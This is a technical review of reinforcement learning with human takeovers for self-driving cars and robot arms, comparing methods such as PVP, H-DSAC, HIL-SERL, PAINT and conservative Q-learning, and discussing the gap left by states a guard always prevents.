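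After taking over, the driver steered back to the lane centre with the automation off. None of this was recorded, so the car had no examples of how to recover from the edge. The driver could also cancel an attempt with an "undo" command, which restored the network to its earlier state. Kendall and colleagues used it when an attempt ended for a reason other than bad driving, often because another driver wanted to use the road. This kept the car from learning to treat these interruptions as its own mistakes, but it also erased what the car might have learned from encountering other drivers.

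In the test, random steering needed a takeover every 7 metres on average, and driving straight at constant speed needed one every 23 metres. The better of the two trained versions needed none in 250 metres. It had driven only 195.5 metres in training, so at least 54 metres of the test road were new to it. The learner could evidently handle some places it had not visited, as long as they resembled the rest of the lane. But one run without a takeover is weak evidence of reliability. A car that needed a takeover every 83 metres on average would still complete such a run about once in 20 tries, and Kendall and colleagues reported each version's best performance.

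### A value with a spread

PVP's network returns one number for each action. H-DSAC's network returns a mean Q and a standard deviation σ, which together describe a bell curve of possible returns. The labels are still +1 for the human's action and −1 for the blocked proposal. Apart from a factor that sets how quickly the spread adapts, the loss for an action with label y amounts to

(y − Q)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

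Suppose the network gives a blocked proposal a mean of 0.4, which is 1.4 away from its label of −1. With a spread of 0.5, the loss is 3.92 − 0.69 = 3.23. With a spread of 1.4, it is 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84. Training therefore moves the mean towards −1 and the spread towards the size of the error, so the spread shrinks as the error does.

For steps without labels, H-DSAC samples a return from the next state's bell curve, discounts it and uses it as the target. It also adds a bonus, which PVP avoided, for randomness in the learner's actions.

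The spread comes from the base algorithm, Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (DSAC), which was designed to keep value networks from overestimating actions. The update divides each correction to the mean by σ², so where returns vary widely, a few erratic targets can't raise the value much. This could also help a guarded learner.

### Whether the spread could flag unfamiliar states

σ is trained to match how much the targets vary, so a wide spread is not a reliable sign that the data do not cover a state. If an action is labelled +1 half the time and −1 half the time, its mean settles at 0 and its spread at 1, however many thousands of examples there are. If the driver always corrects the car in the same way at the lane edge, the labels there never vary and the spread falls towards zero.

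The network has no targets on the verge, so it extrapolates both Q and σ there. Because the nearest examples have a small spread, it could easily return a wrong Q with a small σ. TS2C used disagreement between separately trained networks, which is a better sign of missing data than σ.

Li and colleagues don't test whether the spread, σ, rises in unfamiliar states or predicts crashes, and they publish no measurements of it in familiar or unfamiliar states. They could have tested this by putting the simulated car beyond the point where the human usually stepped in. Even a reliable σ would not make the vehicle slow down, because the policy maximises only the mean and the bonus for randomness.

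Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, do use a measure of uncertainty to decide who drives. Several networks predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. Their "fear" signal is

F = β · ĉ + (1 − β) · σ̂

where ĉ is the predicted danger, σ̂ is the uncertainty and β sets the balance. An expert takes over when F passes a threshold, and the threshold falls when the networks have recently predicted badly. Yet σ̂ is the average of the spreads that the networks give for their own predictions. If one network predicts a gap of 1 metre and another predicts 5 metres, each with a spread of 0.1, σ̂ is 0.1 although they disagree by 4 metres. The lower threshold can make up for this only after the car has seen what really happened. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the signal may be badly calibrated in highly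 unusual situations, which are the ones where a guard matters most.

### Training on campus roads

Li and colleagues trained the vehicle on one campus route, Route 1, and kept Route 2 for testing. The vehicle located itself with a navigation system and detected obstacles with a camera, radar and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The vehicle kept driving under supervision, without the separate attempts used in Kendall's experiment, so the driver's recoveries went into the data along with everything else.

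The learner received the vehicle's speed, its distance from the lane centre, its heading relative to the lane, 240 distances to nearby vehicles and obstacles, and the next 30 checkpoints with driving instructions, but no camera images. Using these inputs instead of images probably narrows the coverage gap, because a large drift differs from a small one mainly in one number. But none of them describes the road surface, so wet grass and dry asphalt can look the same to the learner.

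Training ran for 100,000 steps at 10 decisions a second. That comes to 2 hours and 47 minutes, although Li and colleagues give a total of about two hours. They describe its course as follows:

- Up to 10,000 steps, the vehicle drove almost at random and the driver took over often.
- Between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, takeovers became rarer. The vehicle learned to drive straight, but its speed still fluctuated.
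- At around 50,000 steps, the researchers added harder situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply.
- By 60,000 steps, takeovers had fallen again.
- By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the route without help.

The rise at 50,000 steps is the road trial's best evidence of a coverage gap. After more than an hour of driving, the learner still needed help in situations its training had lacked. It closed much of the gap in about 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, because the driver was there to correct it. Without a driver, the same encounters could have ended in accidents. Part of the rise may reflect the driver's caution, since people are likely to step in sooner when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

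### What the road tests leave out

After training, Li and colleagues tested the vehicle on both routes and described seven situations. On Route 1 it kept its lane, turned left while avoiding a pedestrian, stopped for another pedestrian and took a sharp bend. On Route 2 it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. They reported that it completed all of Route 1, but for Route 2 they described only these three situations.

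The researchers don't report how many test drives they ran, how far the vehicle travelled or how many times a driver had to step in, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the seven successes they chose as examples. They also describe no tests that started from a dangerous position, such as a vehicle already halfway out of its lane or heading for the kerb. Route 2 shows that the learner could handle a road it had not practised on, but not whether it could handle a state that the driver had always prevented.

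Hu and colleagues drove their small ground vehicle 20 times in each of four indoor scenarios, two with fixed obstacles and two with a moving one, and it reached the goal in all 80 trials. HG-DAgger succeeded in 70 and SAC in 47. A perfect record over 80 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3.7 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The vehicle also moved at less than half a metre per second, so it had far more time to react than a car.

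### Fewer crashes in training and in the test

We have to rely on the MetaDrive simulator for numbers on H-DSAC itself. Li and colleagues trained learners on 20 scenes and tested them on 10 others. The guarded learners had a human at a steering wheel. The unguarded ones received a reward for progress and speed, and a penalty of 5 for every collision. We calculated the rates in the fourth column from the published totals.

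| Method | Training steps | Training crashes | Crashes per 1,000 training steps | Crashes per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| PVP | 50,000 | 34 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 49 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 0.70 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56 | 1.1 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| DSAC, no guard | 1,000,000 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| SAC, no guard | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.9 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

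As with EGPO, a learner that had rarely crashed in training drove more safely afterwards. DSAC had 7,440 penalised crashes to learn from, while H-DSAC had 32, none of them labelled. H-DSAC still crashed a third less often in the test, after one-twentieth as many training steps. Unlike in PVP's original experiments, the guard kept most crashes out of the data, cutting crashes per training step to less than a tenth of the unguarded rate.

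The difference in test crashes is also large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 for H-DSAC and 0.08 for DSAC. However, there were only three runs of H-DSAC and ten test scenes. H-DSAC's 0.31 is lower than the 0.39 that Li and colleagues list for a human driver, but the 0.39 and the human's success rate of 0.97 match those in the original PVP study, so they may not come from the same ten scenes.

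All four learners had a human guard, but the two that only copied human driving, IWR and HG-DAgger, crashed far more often than the two that also marked the blocked action as bad with a −1 label. This suggests that the −1 labels provide much of the information a learner would otherwise have to get by crashing.

It is less clear whether H-DSAC's spread helps with the gap in particular. H-DSAC had about half as many test crashes as PVP, but DSAC also had about half as many as SAC, and neither DSAC nor SAC had a guard, so the spread may make value learning more accurate everywhere. The comparison between H-DSAC and PVP is also rough, because their base algorithms differ in other ways.

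### Where a test drive starts

All these simulated test drives begin from ordinary starting positions, so a benchmark like this can miss the gap. For example, a guarded and an unguarded learner might each stray beyond the guard's usual boundary once in 200 drives. If the guarded learner, which has never been there, crashes eight times out of ten, and the unguarded one, which has learned to recover, crashes once in ten, their overall crash rates would be one in 250 drives and one in 2,000. That difference matters a great deal on public roads.

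In a test of 50 ordinary drives, though, the guarded learner has an 82 per cent chance of a perfect score and the unguarded one a 97.5 per cent chance, so most likely both will look perfect. If the researchers instead start all 50 drives just beyond the boundary, they can expect 40 crashes from the guarded learner and 5 from the unguarded one. To estimate the risk on the road, they still have to multiply these crash rates by how often each learner crosses the boundary.

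Testing from ordinary starts is reasonable because it includes both the chance of reaching a dangerous state and the chance of failing in it. But it takes a very large number of drives to reveal rare failures, and the results hold only while conditions stay the same. MetaDrive's crashes are common enough to measure, so its results do count against the strong form of the worry, but they don't show what happens in the rare states that the human always prevented.

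In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a change in safety that hardly shows in the success rate. They retrained a driving model that takes in a camera image, describes in words what it should do and then plans a path. The training took place in the CARLA simulator, with a rule-based program as the guard. The program took over for 2.5 seconds if, for example, it predicted a collision within one second. They also labelled the second before each takeover, using words because there was no expert action to copy. One such label was an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision.

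Adding these early labels, which mark the approach to danger, raised the success rate only from 68.04 to 68.35 per cent, a difference of less than one route on a benchmark of 220. But the car kept a larger margin from things ahead. The average time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something at the current closing speed, rose from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds.

### Marking the seconds before a takeover

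PVP and H-DSAC do not label the drift towards danger, whereas *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) labels it as suspect. The study used 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, with 30 seconds of data before and after each. In the raw logs, 36 per cent of takeovers concerned navigation, 34 per cent lane changes and 22 per cent obstacles. Many drivers evidently stepped in because the car was going the wrong way, which is not necessarily dangerous.

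Ren and colleagues' driving system plans 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, chooses one and plans again a tenth of a second later. It has no value function, but for retraining they built a scorer that ranks such paths and plays much the same role. They created alternative paths for each moment by moving the human's correction forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and by randomly varying the system's own plans. In most of the data, the scorer learns to prefer the path closest to the one the car took. In the six seconds before a takeover, the loss that teaches this preference has only a tenth of its usual weight, and a second loss lowers the recorded path's score relative to the alternatives. If an alternative then scores clearly higher, it replaces the recorded path as the example to copy. This happened in about 34 per cent of the pre-takeover samples they checked.

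The method can teach a car to brake earlier than its driver reacted. But nobody drove the alternative paths, so their scores are still extrapolated. Some corrections left the drivable area when shifted earlier, for instance on a sharply curved ramp, where a turn that fits one position does not fit an earlier one. The scorer has to rate such paths as bad without any examples of a car taking them.

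The methods record quite different things around a takeover, and they also differ in what their tests can reveal:

| Work | Before the takeover | From the takeover on | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and colleagues | Driving rewarded by speed | Nothing, since the attempt ends | One clean run of a 250-metre road |
| Li and colleagues | Driving without labels | Human action marked +1, blocked proposal −1 | Seven situations on campus roads |
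| Gao and colleagues | One second of warnings in words | 2.5 seconds of the program's driving, with words | 220 simulated routes |
| Ren and colleagues | 30 seconds, the last six marked as suspect | 30 seconds of human driving | 587 reconstructed takeover scenes |

Other researchers have also recently tried to get more out of each takeover. In *Learning from Human Driving*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) store both the system's action and the human's, though only in the CARLA simulator. They found takeovers scarce because their system needed help mainly at junctions and in turns. *DTCCL* (2025), a method for autonomous buses, creates good and bad examples from each takeover by changing the movements of the surrounding traffic. On urban bus routes, it improved planning by 48.6 per cent compared with direct retraining.

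Gao and colleagues retrained their model on several mixtures of data, and it drove best when one sample in five came from around takeovers and the rest from ordinary driving. Of all the mixtures they tried, using only samples from around takeovers gave the worst driving.

### Starting where the driver stepped in

Ren and colleagues also tested their system in held-out scenes where people had taken over. They rebuilt these scenes from recorded sensor data so that the system received new camera images and laser measurements as it steered through them. A run failed if the car hit another road user, an obstacle or a kerb, or if the system produced an invalid path.

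The original system got through 71 per cent of the scenes and failed in the other 29 per cent. A takeover is therefore poor evidence that a crash was coming. Some drivers stepped in needlessly, and the test didn't count a wrong turn as a failure. The campus trial lacks this kind of figure for how often a car fails when nobody steps in, in situations where somebody once did.

Copying the recorded driving raised the success rate to 75 per cent, and retraining with the scorer raised it to 82 per cent. Copying alone made the car slightly worse in two of the five kinds of scene, including those where another car cut in. Ren and colleagues argue that copying can reinforce late reactions. With the scorer, success at left turns across oncoming traffic rose from 43 to 72 per cent, but success at passing an obstacle while facing oncoming traffic rose only from 41 to 51 per cent.

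These gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look. Ren and colleagues drew the scenes from the original system's takeovers, so another system with the same overall skill but different weaknesses could do better on them. This affects the comparison between the two retrained systems less. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test can't show whether earlier braking would have surprised the driver behind. And because every scene came from a takeover, the test can't show whether retraining made the car worse in situations where nobody had needed to step in.

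## Mobile robots and robot arms trained with human takeovers

A human guard can often let a robot arm fail, whereas with a car they have to step in before it hits anything. If the arm drops a computer part, someone puts the part back and starts the next attempt. The guard can therefore wait longer before taking over, so the data include more of the arm's mistakes.

### Two mobile robots trained in fifteen minutes

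Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, brought PVP to two real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the labels of +1 and −1 and uses no reward and no pretraining. It also trains the policy to copy the human during takeovers, so the policy π minimises

−Q(s, π(s)) − log π(a_h | s)

where the second term applies only while the human is in control. The copying term holds the policy close to actions the human has shown, so less depends on values that the network extrapolates.

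One robot was a four-legged Unitree Go2, the other a four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. The delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and walking people, using only colour and depth images. Both robots learned to follow a person at a distance of about 4 metres in an empty car park, using the position and size of a box drawn around the person in the camera image.

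Each robot trained for 2,000 steps at five decisions a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. The robot then acted alone in 20 trials of each kind. The baseline was behaviour cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of human control.

| Test | Success with PVP4Real | Success with behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, driving straight | 100% | 25% |
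| Corridor, fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Corridor, walking people | 90% | 45% |
| Corridor, emergency stop | 100% | 60% |
| Following on the Go2, sharp turn | 100% | 0% |

The Go2 also succeeded in all the other person-following trials, while the delivery robot succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent, depending on how the person moved.

The sharp turn is most relevant to coverage, because nobody had demonstrated it in training. The person walked off at a right angle and soon left the camera's view. Peng and colleagues explain that the cloned policy had no examples of what to do next, because a skilled operator hardly ever loses sight of the person. They say takeovers had shown PVP4Real's learner how to recover. That learner had therefore probably already met the situations the turn led to, so the result doesn't show that the robot can handle what its guard always prevented.

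Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The obstacle test counted each obstacle separately. If the passes are independent, a robot that gets past 85 per cent of obstacles gets past three in a row only 61 per cent of the time.

PVP4Real has no label for a collision, so these failures could come from missing labels. The study can't confirm this, because on the real robots it compares PVP4Real only with cloning. It also reports takeover rates only for a simulated driving task, where a trained policy stepped in automatically and PVP4Real needed less help than PVP. For the real robots, readers can't tell whether the supervisor stepped in a metre from the wall or at the last moment. The researchers say they mainly set out to show that the method works on real robots, and they name long-distance navigation and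 manipulation as the next steps.

### Robot arms that are allowed to fail

HIL-SERL, the system Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, gives its learners a signal of success, which PVP lacks. Tech Briefs reports that the study has since appeared in *Science Robotics*.

Before training, a person operates the arm for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier learns to tell them apart, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy. During training it gives the learner a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

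The learner starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while a person watches and takes over when the arm is stuck or in a state it can't get out of. Takeover steps go into both the demonstration buffer and the learner's own buffer, while the learner's steps go only into its own. As in PVP, each training batch draws half its samples from each buffer.

This person corrects mistakes more than they prevent them. Preventing damage is largely the job of a low-level controller. In tasks involving contact, it limits the commands the arm carries out so that the learner can safely try random actions. A human guard keeps the learner from experiencing situations it will later face alone, but the controller doesn't, because it still runs after training.

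Luo and colleagues tested each trained arm 100 times. They trained HG-DAgger, which copies the human's corrections, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. For the two tasks marked with an asterisk, where takeovers are impractical, they compared against plain behaviour cloning instead.

| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | Copying humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory module | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
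| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 100% | 26% |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Handing over an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 100% | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower* | 1.25 hours | 100% | 8% |
| Flipping an object in a pan* | 1 hour | 100% | 46% |

The arms succeeded in all 1,200 trials, including those on five further tasks. In the learning curves shown, takeovers fell to zero by the end of training.

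### What a failed attempt adds to the value function

Suppose an arm presses a memory module into its slot at a slight angle, and this works two times in ten. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns nothing, the value of the tilted press settles near 0.2, ignoring the discount factor. The value of a straight press that works nine times in ten settles near 0.9. Under PVP, if a person always corrected the tilt, the tilted press would get a value of −1, whether it would have failed eight times in ten or every time.

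HIL-SERL's training includes failures, so its values depend on how often an action fails but not on how bad the failure is. A module that slips harmlessly and one that ends up with bent pins both earn a reward of 0.

Luo and colleagues also examined what the value network had learned about the memory module. They added random noise of up to 0.2 to each action, on a scale from −1 to 1, and measured how much the value changed. During training, the arm's movements narrowed into a funnel leading to the slot. Inside the funnel, values became higher and more sensitive to the noise, usually because a different action had a much lower value. The network had learned where a small error matters. But the narrowing also meant that later data came from a shrinking region, even though no guard was causing it.

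The learner needed more than its own failures. When the researchers gave it 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory module in 48 per cent of trials and never fitted the dashboard. Without demonstrations or takeovers, it failed every trial of the three tasks they tried. An arm that never succeeds receives only zero rewards, so it can't tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The Jenga learner had no takeovers, because nobody can correct a whipping motion partway through. It had 30 demonstrations and was free to topple the tower, and it reached 100 per cent success.

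The comparison with HG-DAgger, which learns by copying, doesn't isolate the effect of seeing failures either. HG-DAgger's published success rates average 54 per cent on the ten tasks with takeovers. HIL-SERL learned from failed attempts that HG-DAgger did not use, but it also trained with a reward and could learn a faster or more reliable way from its own successes.

### Takeovers that last too long

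Waiting longer to take over causes a problem if the person then finishes the task. Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, which make the value function overestimate, especially early in training. This is probably because the value of the human's success spreads to the states before it. Suppose the arm has pushed a cable into an awkward position and the person needs 20 steps to rescue the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, the human's first action is worth about 0.82. An undertrained network may assign a similar value to the learner's own action there, and so rate pushing the cable into that position as a good move, even though the learner would succeed from there only one time in ten.

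The researchers found that learning went faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise left the arm to explore. After a short correction, the learner has to finish the task itself, and the data include any failures.

Luo and colleagues also disturbed the trained arms by moving the motherboard during an insertion, changing the shape of the timing belt and forcing grippers open so that the arms lost their objects. The arms adjusted or picked the objects up again. Luo and colleagues attribute these recoveries to the learner's own exploration in training, which is plausible because an arm that may drop things gets practice at picking them up. But they show examples without counting successes and failures. The campus vehicle's tests included no disturbances of this kind.

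They also state that they did not vary the conditions extensively or test the arms in unstructured surroundings. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) does address changed conditions, with a method that turns occasional takeovers into a continuous reward signal. Across six tasks, the method reduced the loss of performance under those conditions by 47.6 per cent.

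### A guard that watches for stalled progress

*UniIntervene* hands much of the human's work in HIL-SERL to a program. Its guard is a recovery policy with a learned trigger, and the human stays available for emergencies. The trigger depends on a proxy value V, which estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. A low value alone doesn't set it off, because an arm often passes through awkward positions on the way to success. The risk at step t is instead

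R_t = (1 − V_t) · Σ γ_r^i · (ε − ΔV_{t−i})

Here ΔV is the change in value over one step, ε = 0.005 is the progress expected per step, and γ_r = 0.9 gives recent steps more weight. The sum runs over the last eight steps. A network learns to predict R_t, and the system converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1. The recovery policy takes over when the score reaches 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted risk of zero.

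Suppose the value has stayed at 0.3 for eight steps. The weights add up to 5.7, so the risk is 0.7 × 5.7 × 0.005, or about 0.02, and the guard steps in. If the value instead rises by 0.02 in each of seven steps and then falls by 0.05, the sum is about −0.015, and the guard lets the arm continue.

"Risk" in this formula means lack of progress, not danger. An arm moving quickly towards its goal would have a low risk even if it were about to knock over a glass, unless the value network had learned that such attempts fail.

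After the trigger fires, the system searches a memory of earlier attempts for the situation most like the present one. Each stored situation is paired with a better one that the same attempt reached later, and the recovery policy steers towards that better one.

The researchers tested the system on five tasks with a single arm. They measured success in 20 trials per task and human takeovers as a share of all training steps.

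| Training method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with a failure predictor | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The saving in human work is large, but the gain in success, 88 trials out of 100 instead of 81, could be chance. It may also be partly due to the recovery policy. The researchers don't state whether they switched that policy off for these trials, and their formal description lets it override the learner at deployment.

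The remembered goals helped with recovery but not with deciding when to step in. When the researchers removed them, the trigger was as accurate as before, but success on two tasks fell from 95 to 85 per cent.

### Whether a guard can inherit the gap

The trigger learns from recorded attempts, not from human judgements of danger. The researchers train the proxy value on successful and failed attempts, then freeze it. They scan each attempt for stretches where the value declines, stays flat or drops suddenly, and train the trigger to recognise them.

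If people guarded the recorded attempts, some dangerous stretches may look like progress. Suppose that an attempt lasts 100 steps, the arm drifts into trouble between steps 40 and 50, and a person rescues it. If the attempt is recorded as a success, the labels for the proxy value rise by 0.01 per step throughout, including from 0.40 to 0.50 during the drift. That is twice the trigger's expected rate of progress, so a value network that closely fit these labels would not trigger a call for help.

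Failed attempts that pass through similar positions pull the value down again. On recorded insertion tasks held out for validation, the value averaged 0.53 in successful attempts and 0.09 in failed ones. This guard therefore has information about failure that PVP's learner lacks, but only if someone once let that kind of failure happen.

The recovery memory is more exposed. It keeps only stretches that begin at a reasonably high value, which leaves out recoveries from the worst positions. It also always returns its closest entry, however poor the match. The researchers found that the matches were close, but they checked this on the training attempts. They acknowledge that recovery may be less reliable for kinds of failure that the memory doesn't contain. The study doesn't include a test that leaves one kind of failure out of all the training data, which would show how much less reliable recovery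 becomes.

So a guard trained on guarded data can have the same gap, and the gap may be harder to notice in the learned guard. A human supervisor who has never seen an arm jam a cable still knows that a jammed cable is bad, but the proxy value is based only on the recorded attempts.

### Asking for help after the mistake

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had a person step in after the learner got stuck, rather than before. Their method, PAINT, lets the learner enter irreversible states, from which it can't recover by itself, and then ask a person to reset it. They tested it only in simulation, on four tasks. In one task an arm could drop a mug out of reach, and in another it could knock a peg off a table. In the third a running robot could land on its back, and the fourth was a maze with trenches.

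At each reset, the person also labels the states since the previous reset as reversible or irreversible. Once the mug is out of reach it stays there, so a single boundary separates the reversible states from the irreversible ones. The person can find it by checking the middle state, then the middle of the half that contains the boundary, and continuing to halve. For a stretch of 200,000 steps between resets, 18 checks are enough. In the maze, Xie and colleagues labelled 200,000 states with about 3,260 checks.

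Any action that leads to an irreversible state then has the value

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

where R_min is the lowest possible reward and ε is now an extra penalty. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is −10. An action that keeps the mug within reach is worth at least 0 + 0.99 × (−10), or −9.9. In a world without chance events, the action that avoids the irreversible state therefore always has the higher value. Like PVP's −1, the value is the same for every such failure, however costly. But it rests on where the mug actually landed, whereas PVP's label rests on a person's guess about where it would have gone.

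A classifier estimates the probability that the current state is reversible, and the learner calls for help when the estimate falls below 0.5. It then acts at random until the reset, for 300 steps in the two arm tasks. A guard would prevent these random actions, but they give the classifier more varied examples of irreversible states, and in the maze they clearly improved learning. The arm learners needed about 80 resets with the mug and 124 with the peg, roughly one every 25,000 steps.

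One experiment changed only how PAINT treats unlabelled states. States from the current stretch have no labels until the next reset, so PAINT uses its classifier's estimates in the meantime. With these estimates, the learner succeeded at the mug task almost every time. When Xie and colleagues instead treated all unlabelled states as reversible, success fell to about 60 per cent, although the learner requested about as many resets. PVP makes a similar assumption when it treats uninterrupted driving as approved.

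Labelling errors also hurt performance in the maze, and marking dangerous states as safe did more harm than the reverse. The learner succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the researchers marked one in five trench states as reversible, and 80 per cent of the time when they instead marked one in five of the safe states next to the trenches as irreversible. In both cases the method was already taking a majority vote among neighbouring states to correct such errors.

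PAINT's classifier may also label a new kind of irreversible state as reversible if it first appears late in training, which would delay the call for help. The mug learner had a head start because the researchers gave it 1,000 randomly generated examples of irreversible states before it began. In the maze, the trained classifier labeled everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the learner could have returned. Those labels keep the learner on its route but would be of little use if something pushed it off.

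### Timing as a design choice

The table orders the cases roughly by how late the guard acts.

| Case | When the guard acts | What the data record about failure | Best-documented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP4Real | When the supervisor objects to an action | The blocked action, marked −1 | 80 to 100% in 20 trials per test |
| UniIntervene | When progress has stalled over about eight steps | Failed attempts, with low values throughout | 88% in 100 trials, perhaps with the guard on |
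| HIL-SERL | When the arm is stuck or can't recover | Failed attempts without reward | 100% in 100 trials per task |
| HIL-SERL, Jenga | Never | Failed attempts without reward | 100% in 100 trials |
| PAINT | After an irreversible state and some random actions | Where the irreversible part began, with a fixed low value | Almost 100% on the mug task, in simulation |

In these studies, robots did better when their guards stepped in later, but the tasks and feedback also differed, so this comparison can't show that waiting helps. Results varied even for the same method. Luo and colleagues reported that HIL-SERL inserted memory modules in 100 per cent of trials, while UniIntervene reported 85 per cent but also required the module to latch.

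Comparisons within single studies suggest that a guard can step in too late or too early. Luo and colleagues' dashboard learner made no progress without takeovers. Xie and colleagues' learner asks for help when a classifier puts its probability of recovering below a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 worked well in all three tasks they tried, but 0.9, which makes the learner ask while recovery still looks fairly likely, sometimes gave worse results. Replacing the classifier with a trigger based on low value halved the number of resets, but the learner ended up much less successful.

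The evidence for recording failures is stronger, because the mug experiment changed only the assumed labels and the learner still asked for help about as often.

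## Methods that give values to states the guard hides

Unlike a robot arm, a car can't safely fail and try again, so its designers need values for dangerous states it has never visited. They can give low values to all unfamiliar states, predict where a blocked action would have led, or ask people to judge simulated accidents. Each approach replaces missing data with an assumption, which is hardest to check in the states the guard keeps the car from reaching.

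### Low values for unfamiliar actions

Pessimistic methods deliberately lower the values that a network extrapolates for untried actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this for learners that have only a fixed set of data. In one version of their method, training reduces the following loss, averaged over the recorded states:

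α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_d)] + ½ · [Q(s, a_d) − y]²

The sum runs over all actions, a_d is the recorded action, y is its temporal-difference target, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The highest values dominate the sum, so the first bracket mostly lowers the value of whichever action the network overrates, while raising the value of the recorded one. The second bracket keeps the recorded action's value close to its target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains that the penalty should fall mainly on unfamiliar actions, because the data constrain the values of familiar ones.

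Suppose a learner's table of values for the lane edge gives turning back a 10 and steering outward a 12. The target for turning back is also 10, and the guard has never allowed steering outward. With α = 1, three full-size corrections by conservative Q-learning change the values to about 10.5 and 10.1, so the learner prefers to turn back. With more training, the value of turning back settles near 10 and the value of steering outward keeps falling. Unlike PVP, conservative Q-learning also lowers the values of swerves that the learner has never proposed, as long as the state is in the data.

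Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, a policy's learned value at any recorded state is no higher than its true value. For simplicity, they assume that the data contain every action at those states, which isn't true of guarded data. In experiments on standard sets of recorded data, the method often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

Conservative Q-learning also learned to drive safely from the machine teacher's records in the EGPO study, though its conservative term failed when used alone in PVP. The quality of the records matters too. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated walking and running robots as the share of random data mixed with expert data grew. Guarded training produces a similar mixture, since the early data contain a beginner's driving alongside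 the guard's corrections.

### What pessimism guarantees, and where it stops

The guarantee is easiest to follow in a simpler method, which subtracts a penalty from the value of each state-action pair according to how often the pair occurs in the data. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses a method of this kind. If each penalty is at least as large as the possible error in the estimate, the learned policy's true return is no lower than its pessimistic estimate. The learner chose that policy because no other had a higher estimate. And any other policy's estimate falls short of its true return by at most twice the penalties it would collect. The learned policy's return is therefore at least

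return of any other policy − 2 · discounted penalties of that policy

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If a careful driver stays where the data are plentiful and incurs a penalty of 0.01 at each step, the learner's return is at most 2 × 0.01 × 100 = 2 lower than that driver's. For a policy that crosses the verge, the penalties may be too large for the guarantee to be useful, but we don't want the learner to match that policy.

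Jiang and Xie distinguish between data that cover all policies and data that cover a single policy. Pessimistic methods need only the second kind, as long as the covered policy is good. This suits guarded training, because a guard leaves careful driving in the data.

However, the guarantee is about average return under the conditions in which the data were collected. If a gust of wind stronger than any in training pushes the car onto the verge, every action there is unfamiliar. In this invented example, the lowest possible value is −100:

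| Action on the verge | True value | Times in the data | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease back towards the road | −1 | 0 | −100 |
| Brake hard | −20 | 0 | −100 |
| Steer hard towards the road | −60 | 0 | −100 |

The low values would have been a good reason to stay off the verge, but they don't help a car already there. The algorithm in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* breaks ties at random, which gives an average result of −27 here, whereas easing back would have given −1.

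Conservative Q-learning doesn't ensure that the values of states on the verge are low. Its penalty averages over recorded states only, so the network extrapolates the values of all other states. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the learned policy may encounter unfamiliar states once it is in use. Pessimism can make a crossing less likely, but the learner still needs another source of information about how to recover.

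### Turning one takeover into fifty preferences

Predictive Preference Learning, or PPL, gets some of that information from a forecast. Once a second, a program predicts the path the car would take if the learner repeated its current action for the next ten steps, and draws it on the supervisor's screen. If the path ends in a crash, the supervisor can take over before the car gets there. Taking over early keeps the car even further from danger, so the predicted states have to make up for more missing experience.

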